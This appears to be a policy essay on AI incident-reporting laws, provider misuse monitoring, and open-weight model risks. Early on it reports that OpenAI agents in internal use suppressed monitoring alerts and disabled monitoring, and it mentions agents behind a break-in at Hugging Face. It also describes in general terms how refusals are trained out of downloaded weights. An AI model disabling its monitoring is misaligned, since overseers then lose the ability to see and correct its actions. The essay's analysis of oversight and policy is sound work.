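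OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a new system for detecting when agents act against its instructions. Publishing the reports was useful, but OpenAI did so after the damage was done and on its own schedule.

The complaint also mentions an event that fits SB 53 better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. This would be reportable under the law if the agents did it by deceiving the company, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI also sent California an incident report.

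Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer can't have financial ties, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the full versions of redacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audits cover the safety framework, release reports and internal-use summaries, but the incident-reporting rules are in a different part of the act, so an auditor might check whether a company has a process for handling incidents without checking whether it reported every one.

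### Could one report serve several governments?

From 2027, a developer could have to report a single serious cyberattack by a model to at least five offices: one each in California, New York and Brussels, and two in Illinois. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the New York law "another unique state standard". Companies reasonably object that their security staff should be stopping an attack instead of filing reports.

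Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for all three states, and their definitions of an incident are almost identically worded. So a developer can decide once whether an event qualifies, write one short statement within 72 hours, and send it to every state office. The separate registrations, fees and audits are probably a bigger burden than the incident reports.

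Pritzker's defence of the Illinois law, in the Daily Herald, was that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. One candidate is the proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act. All three states have a way to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own, but their conditions differ:

- California can accept a federal rule on incidents that is about as strict as its own.
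- New York can do the same, but still wants a copy of each report when the developer sends it to federal officials.
- Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

A federal law that covered only incident reports could therefore simplify matters in California and New York but not in Illinois, unless Congress overrode the state laws. A 15-day federal deadline would match California's, but New York would have good reason to reject it as weaker than its own 72-hour deadline.

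International sharing is at an earlier stage. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a deadline, a signatory could wait two months to send an alert and not clearly break its promise. The promise could still help, because an attack on a company in one country may be the first warning for another.

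### Do short deadlines produce bad reports?

A company knows very little three days after an attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published its first account on July 16 and a detailed reconstruction on July 27, and later corrected the reported length of the attack and its description of the datasets. On July 30 it also corrected what it had said about other organisations' involvement. A regulator who acted on the first account could have questioned the wrong company.

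The reporting rules mostly allow developers to file a first report before they have all the facts. In the three states, that report needs little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend it later. Under the EU Code, the developer can leave the root cause analysis for later and note what it doesn't know yet. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

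Fear of liability may lead some companies to report trivial events to protect themselves, and others to report nothing because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to reduce underreporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Because the states' definitions are narrow, too few reports seem a greater danger than too many. Adding weight theft and serious unauthorised cyberattacks to these definitions would probably produce only a few more reports a year from each developer.

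### Does anyone have time to read the reports?

A 72-hour reporting deadline achieves little if nobody reads the report for two weeks. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to stop a model. Its most useful response may be to forward the report to somebody who can act, such as CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The EU can go further and ask a provider to withdraw a model.

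New York and Illinois cover the cost of running their programmes by charging large developers, so their offices can hire specialists without competing with schools and hospitals for money. SB 53 has no such charge. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have called for a much larger staff at the AI Office, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A team of technical reviewers shared by the three states would probably be cheaper than three separate teams and would be more likely to notice that two companies had reported the same kind of failure.

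### Should incident reports stay secret?

An incident report may describe a flaw that attackers could still use. California's legislators gave this as a reason for exempting the reports from public records requests. It is a good reason in the first days after an attack, but a much weaker one once the company has repaired the flaw.

The Hugging Face case shows how much the public currently depends on developers for information. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24, AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it 33 days later. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish the report.

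Federal secrecy could also limit what the states learn. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore excuse a developer from reporting an incident to California, if the agreement counts as a contract and doesn't allow even a confidential report to the state.

Regulators could publish a short notice of each incident after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, stating the developer's name, the type of failure and whether the developer had fixed it. A developer could ask for more time if it had not yet fixed the flaw. The notices would tell other developers about failures that might affect their own models, and outsiders could check whether companies had reported incidents that later come up in court cases.

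## How is misuse detected after release?

Governments learn about misuse mainly from providers, which report only what they notice and choose to share, and from victims, who usually come forward after an attack.

### How does a provider watch a hosted model?

Monitoring starts with classifiers, which score each request and answer for signs of a particular kind of harm and block the answer if the score is high enough. Running an accurate classifier on every message takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. The first can flag many harmless messages without inconveniencing users, because a flag alone never causes a refusal.

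Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new models until it could improve these filters.

A single conversation often reveals little about misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud wasn't visible in any one exchange. Providers therefore also look for patterns within an account and across accounts that seem related.

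Human investigators take over when the automated systems find something serious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how they work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and sometimes alert governments or other companies. Some leads also come from outside partners or public sources.

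Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The total includes people who broke other terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, so dangerous misuse didn't necessarily rise eightfold. About 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 of them won, roughly one in nine. Some wrongly banned users probably never appealed.

A ban may not last long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Identity checks at sign-up make it harder for banned users to return.

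Companies refer misuse to the authorities most routinely when it involves child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploads against known images. Matching works well because somebody has already identified the material, but no comparable list exists for new cyberattacks. Neither company seems to publish a count of referrals for hacking or biology.

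### How many false alarms does a good filter raise?

Serious misuse is rare, so most of a filter's alarms are false even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented. The filter raises

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

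Only about one in 100 of the filter's flags is correct, so a provider that banned every flagged user would ban about 99 innocent users for each guilty one.

A second check can remove most of this burden. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful sessions that reach it, and a human reviewer then spends 10 minutes on each remaining alarm.

| Set-up | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
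|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| Second check wrongly flags 10% of what it sees | 9.4 | 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| Second check wrongly flags 2% of what it sees | 9.4 | 20 | 32% | 5 hours |

In exchange, the provider misses one more harmful session in every two million. The table probably makes this tradeoff look better than it is. The harmless sessions that reach the second check are the confusing ones, such as a virologist's questions about a dangerous virus, and a second classifier that resembles the first will make many of the same mistakes. The second check helps most if it uses different information, such as the account's history.

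In a trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags instead of 3,800. If only 10 of the million were harmful, at least 490 of the 500 flags would still be mistakes. That many mistakes is tolerable when the only consequence is a refused answer, but a provider needs much stronger evidence before banning a user or calling the police.

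Good leads also raise the share of alarms that are real. If a tip from a security company lets investigators focus on a group of accounts in which 1,000 sessions per million are harmful, the same first filter raises about 990 true alarms and 999 false ones per million sessions, so about half of the alarms are real.

### What do providers keep, and what can a government demand?

When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

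Some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their requests or the answers. The 30-day retention rule introduced with Fable 5 in June ended this for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the change by saying that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one when, for example, the automated systems flag it, and they can't alter the log that records each access.

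OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to a valid legal demand or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic has a similar policy. The table shows the requests that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for late 2025, along with OpenAI's newer totals. The number in brackets is how many requests led to disclosure. OpenAI's page for 2026 doesn't give this number.

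| Type of request | Anthropic, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as a name or email address | 20 (7) | 224 (146) | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 2 (2) | 75 (62) | 146 |
| Emergencies | 0 | 10 (1) | 28 |

Anthropic reports US national security requests separately, a year late and only as a range. For 2024 the range was 0 to 99.

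The numbers are growing quickly but are still tiny for services with so many users. These requests also work only when an investigator already has a particular account or suspect in mind. A police force can ask what one person wrote to ChatGPT, but it can't easily use a warrant to find out whether anyone is using ChatGPT to plan a cyberattack. It depends on the provider to notice such use and volunteer the information.

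### What did providers report in 2026?

Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of operations aimed at more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The report's largest figures are for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy it. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

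Apart from one distillation case, none of the reported misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. This could mean the stronger safeguards on those models work. For example, a researcher studying dangerous bird flu strains ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the better ones blocked the work. It could also mean that some misuse of the stronger models went unnoticed. The report doesn't provide a way to distinguish between these explanations.

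Misuse for hacking seems to be getting more serious. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't representative, and they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

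OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no response. A related network spread false claims that OpenAI had leaked its users' data. The findings may well be right, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in publicising a foreign campaign against itself.

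In May, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's findings that, by September, attackers were moving from simple prompts to more autonomous use of AI and stealing access to paid AI services.

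These findings can't be added together because Anthropic counts accounts and exchanges, OpenAI counts networks, and Google describes individual discoveries. Each company also chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". The companies can't count misuse they didn't notice, and they can't monitor models that people run on their own computers, which OpenAI believes some Chinese influence operations prefer.

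### What do victims and official agencies see?

National cyber agencies such as the UK's NCSC and CISA in the United States learn about attacks from the victims. A hospital or ministry reports stolen files, strange logins or malicious software, but usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the software. Even Hugging Face, an AI company, disclosed July's break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

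Johnson reports that the NCSC is tracking a rise in AI-assisted hacks. Any rise could be partly due to investigators looking harder for signs of AI, and the agencies have nothing like a provider's logs to check against.

Companies are better placed to detect misuse when they have evidence from both the use of their models and investigations of attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the use of Google's Gemini models and on investigations at victims' organisations by Mandiant, Google's security business. In the Russian case, Microsoft published an account of one of the group's theft methods in July, two months before Anthropic described how the group used Claude.

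Comparing the two kinds of evidence could also give a rough estimate of what providers miss. Suppose that a provider finds 100 AI-assisted operations, that agencies independently learn of 50 from victims, and that 10 are on both lists. The provider found 10 of the agencies' 50, or 20%. If it found 20% of all operations, the total is

100 ÷ 0.20 = 500.

The figures are invented, and the method assumes that the two lists are independent. In practice, both sides are more likely to notice big, clumsy operations, so the true total would probably be higher than 500. Even so, an estimate like this would be far more useful to a government than another collection of striking cases. Providers and agencies would have to compare their lists, which they could do in confidence.

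### Why do providers need to share what they find?

An attacker can use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to edit pictures. The company whose model edits the pictures may see nothing wrong with its part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes people who use different models at different stages.

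Providers could identify attackers more reliably by sharing what they notice. Suppose again that 10 users in a million are attackers, and that three providers each notice something about the same customer that is 100 times as common among attackers as among other users. For any one provider, the odds that this customer is an attacker rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, far too low to justify a ban. If the signals are independent and the providers combine them, the odds rise to about 10 to 1 that the customer is an attacker.

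Anthropic told the other providers what it had found in the dating-app case, and shared its findings about the virus researchers' platform with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. Such sharing seems to happen case by case. A permanent arrangement would be faster, but the providers are competitors and would need clear rules about what they may tell each other.

Sharing warnings would also require safeguards against spreading mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in six months. If every provider automatically copied its bans, each of those users could have lost access to all the major models at once, and would have had to appeal to each company separately. Providers that receive a warning should therefore check their own evidence before acting. Providers should also share corrections as quickly as accusations.

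### How could governments monitor misuse themselves?

The simplest step is to make threat reports regular and comparable. Providers could give officials the same few figures every quarter, such as the number of confirmed cases of each kind, how the provider found them and how long each had lasted. These figures would be separate from incident reports, which have their own legal deadlines and cover only much more serious events.

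Officials could also keep testing models after release by sending the same set of forbidden requests to the public version every month and after each update, to see whether the filters have weakened. This needs no user data. It can't show who is misusing a model, but it might reveal a flaw in the safeguards before many people find it.

Surveys could detect harm that nobody reports. Governments already ask random samples of people about crime, partly because many victims never go to the police. Similar questions about fraud and hacking would help. But many victims won't know that AI was involved; the 25,000 people on the dating apps, for example, thought they were talking to humans.

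Reading random conversations in providers' logs is a very poor way for auditors to find rare misuse. If a filter misses 5 harmful sessions in every million, an auditor who reads 1,000 unflagged sessions has about a 0.5% chance of finding even one, and would invade the privacy of up to 1,000 people.

A better audit would plant test sessions in the traffic and count how many the provider catches. If the provider catches all 300 planted sessions, it probably misses fewer than 1% of sessions like these. The auditor doesn't need to read any customer's conversations. The planted sessions have to resemble real misuse, though, and they won't include new kinds of attack.

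### What are the objections to monitoring?

People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble. Once a provider stores those conversations, thieves could steal them and courts or governments could demand them. The conversations would reveal far more than public posts, which governments have shown interest in monitoring. For example, OpenAI banned accounts, probably linked to China's public security system, whose users wanted help designing a system to monitor what people say online.

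Anthropic explained in its September report that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" with defensive value, so providers can see threats that governments can't. In one case, the company learned from a researcher's progress reports that the work belonged to a national research programme. This is valuable intelligence for Western officials, but it also partly justifies businesses' worries about their own secrets. A foreign drug company might avoid American models for this reason, even if its work is legitimate.

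The 30-day data retention rule for Fable 5 caused immediate problems because it overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers objected, partly over compliance with the EU's data protection law, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September, Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

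This answers much, but not all, of the objection from businesses. Anthropic promised "complete privacy", but its systems still have to examine the data to find misuse. If a customer chooses fully automated review, no person checks the alarms, and most alarms are false. The arrangement also suits a regulated bank much better than a company that nobody has vetted.

While the new system rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no stored data, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests. However, Anthropic required retention so that it could search stored conversations for patterns, and it can't do that for these customers.

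Government access needs stricter limits than a provider's own monitoring, because a government can do more to a person than close an account. Officials can often do their work with technical details, such as the web addresses an attacker used, without seeing any conversations. Anthropic published such details for several of its cases. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, because it wasn't claiming that the scientists intended harm. If officials want to read what a particular person wrote, they can ask a judge for a warrant, as they already do for email.

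## What can be done about models anyone can download?

Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor them, update its filters, limit it to trusted partners or withdraw it. This loss of control matters more now because the best downloadable models have become good at hacking. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), a Chinese open-weight model did about as well on three simulated company networks as a model that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations.

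### Which tools still work after publication?

Of the tools in the table, only testing has to come before publication.

| Tool | How it helps | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before publication | Finds dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the weights back | A developer that publishes anyway |
| Rules for hosting companies | Hosts check customers, monitor use and can drop a model | Private hardware and hosts abroad |
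| Rules for app stores and download sites | They remove harmful apps and altered models | Existing copies and other sites |
| Purchasing rules | Agencies and contractors avoid certain models | Attackers, who don't sell to the government |
| Criminal law | Punishes hacking or fraud whatever tool the criminal used | People the police can't identify or reach |
| Defence of likely targets | Makes an attack fail whichever model helped with it | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |

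Some developers offer a model as a hosted service shortly before publishing its weights, which gives outsiders time to test it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 17, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27 (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). The American and British testing institutes published a joint assessment on July 23. Neither government could have ordered a company in Beijing to keep the weights secret, but a bad result would have given hosting companies and defenders a few days' notice.

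Hosting companies are a more useful point of control than they might seem, because the largest models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, as Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports. Even at half a byte each, they would fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes,

nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore go through a hosting company or rent the hardware, and either kind of supplier could check who its customers are. This won't stop a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre. It also won't work for smaller models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out.

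### Why can people remove the safeguards?

Training stores a model's skills and its refusals in the same weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, rewarding it for complying until it stops refusing. This costs little compared with the original training because the model already has the skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing.

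Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix their copies. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker wouldn't. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, uses this to explain why some safety laws would in effect ban open release without saying so. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers duties after release that they couldn't carry out on copies outside their control.

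Sometimes there is nothing to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers used it as it was.

A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill. This probably works better for biology than for hacking, since a model that can write and debug software already has much of what a hacker needs. A determined user could add the missing material through further training, though that takes more expertise than removing the model's refusals.

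### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, by an average of four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index. It found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. The time since that date was that day's lag, and Epoch averaged the daily lags. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as matching a given date's best model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

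That is a generous test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already 153 days old, scored 153.5, so on a plain comparison of scores K2.6 was at least five months behind. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in points was 8, and at the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the frontier needs

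8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to move that far. Epoch also gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. And closed developers don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves some of those out.

The lag in hacking is a separate measurement, and on most estimates it is longer.

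| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, for GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers the top open-weight model on Epoch's separate cyber index. The estimates use different tests, so the table can't show whether the gap has narrowed since July. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

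### What have official tests found?

When Kimi K3 came out in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap in general capability to weeks. Its hacking results were much weaker. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

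By the autumn that reassurance was out of date, because NIST had named a newer model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, according to the House committee. The committee also cites an American developer's finding that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee doesn't name the developer, which presumably competes with Zhipu, so NIST's finding deserves more weight.

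Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and Moonshot published its weights in November. On a small simulated company network, the model completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Claude Mythos 5 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results are best described as comparable. Each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could solve a test called Zero Energy. The networks had no human defenders.

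A government relying only on the July assessment would have badly underestimated the open-weight models available by November. Official testers need to repeat their work with every major release and display the test date as prominently as the score.

### How much warning does a closed model give?

If open-weight models reliably gain the abilities of closed ones some months later, defenders can use each new ability in a closed model to predict what open-weight models will be able to do. That gives them time to prepare while the provider can still filter requests and ban attackers, before the ability appears in models that no provider can control this way. AISI now describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "advance notice".

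The idea predates the current models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that governments should use it to prepare, since they can't keep an AI capability scarce forever. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) made a broader case for adaptation and sorted the preparations into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage.

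OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy, on September 3, 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, one will solve it between early January and early April 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

The warning period starts when defenders learn about an ability, which need not be the day of general release. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but in April it announced what such a model could do. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model on a fixed date six months from now. If the closed developer says nothing about its model until it launches in two months, the public gets four months' warning instead of six. A developer that delays release out of caution can therefore shorten the warning for everyone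 else, unless it tells defenders about the ability in the meantime.

The argument has several weak points. The average lag covers many skills, but governments have to prepare for particular ones. An open-weight developer could be a year behind overall and still be close to the frontier in one dangerous field. Estimates like those for hacking don't seem to exist for biology, where a mistake could do far more harm. Officials should also plan for the short end of a range, because a hospital that expects to have seven months to prepare won't be ready if it gets only four.

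A second weakness is that developers can copy a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The House committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. If that is right, releasing a closed model gives warning of what downloadable models may soon be able to do, but also shortens that warning by giving other developers answers to train on. A limited preview should slow copying, since the provider knows every customer.

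*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made copying harder, partly by stopping users from editing the conversation history. It adds that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist because of distillation, though Zhipu was already on it. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify copiers and consider sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

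If a model's weights are stolen, there might be no warning. The thief gets the full-strength model immediately, possibly before its developer has announced it. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so one very capable attacker would have its abilities without anyone else knowing. If the thief published the weights, anyone could download them the same day.

So the lag is useful for planning, but it is a pattern in past releases, and no law or treaty holds it in place.

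### What do the House chairmen recommend?

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies' products (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

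The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast, since anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. But it may be easier to replace. DoorDash's longest estimate was six months, for one model embedded in a larger system. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they remain concerned about flaws and hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may miss.

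The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones, and the last two rows of the table come from the report's own headings. The recommendations address two different problems, and most help with only one.

| Recommendation | Effect on dependence | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Build American open-weight models | Gives companies an alternative | None, or adds another model to misuse |
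| Sourcing standard and "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product | Shows what is running where | None |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Removes them where failure would hurt most | None |
| Test Chinese models systematically | Finds flaws before companies adopt a model | Warns defenders about new abilities |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Little | Makes attacks harder |
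| Penalise illicit copying | May slow Chinese developers | May lengthen the warning |

The chairmen's most alarming example belongs in the last column. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No purchasing rule would have prevented this, because the attacker could use DeepSeek whether or not the banks did. Banning Chinese models from power stations may be sensible for other reasons, but it wouldn't make a government less exposed to this kind of attack.

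Hedlin argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer American open-weight models a national priority. American developers could test more thoroughly and exclude more of the dangerous material from training, but once they published the weights, an attacker could remove the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

### What is the case for openness?

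The House committee chairmen acknowledge in their letter to DoorDash that companies choose these models for their "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Mozilla found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use than American frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Cheap alternatives also limit what closed developers can charge, so people who never download a model benefit too.

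Openness also helps with safety, because researchers can examine the weights directly, without needing the developer's permission or letting it choose which version they see. AISI, which spends much of its time on the dangers of open models, counts safety research among the models' benefits, along with private hosting and adaptation to particular tasks. Nobel and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, which matched leading closed models at diagnosing complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to anyone.

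The strongest recent argument for downloadable models is that businesses can keep using them without depending on the developer. When a dispute between Anthropic and a government forced the company to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access within hours. A business that had downloaded its model could have kept using it, but only the version it already had. Access to later versions is less certain. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

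Publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically spread power, either. Large companies can use free models to weaken their competitors, and Moonshot has commercial reasons for publishing. Demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days of launch, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve the customers Moonshot can't.

Nobel and colleagues argue that the choice between "open" and "closed" is too crude. A developer can decide separately whether to share each of its training data, source code, weights and records of how people use the model. For an especially dangerous model, it could publish the test results and training methods and let vetted researchers examine the weights on its own computers. This would preserve much of the scrutiny that open release allows, but a hospital or start-up could not get its own copy.

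Open developers have had little chance to make these points in Washington. Stan reports that the White House largely left them out when it previewed its secret review framework to selected companies. If officials extend the framework to open-weight models, as they have considered doing, they will need advice from people who know which duties a developer can still perform after releasing a model's weights.

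### Can society prepare for models it can't control?

Resilience means reducing the harm that people can do with an ability once they have it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting their spread will be enough. They also expect organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and one of their aims is to speed up institutional change.

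Patching software is the most familiar defense that works whether an attacker uses a Chinese model, a stolen American one or no AI at all. The defender doesn't have to know which, because the patch removes the flaw itself. The obstacle is still the shortage of people to write patches, so governments could pay for more open-source maintainers.

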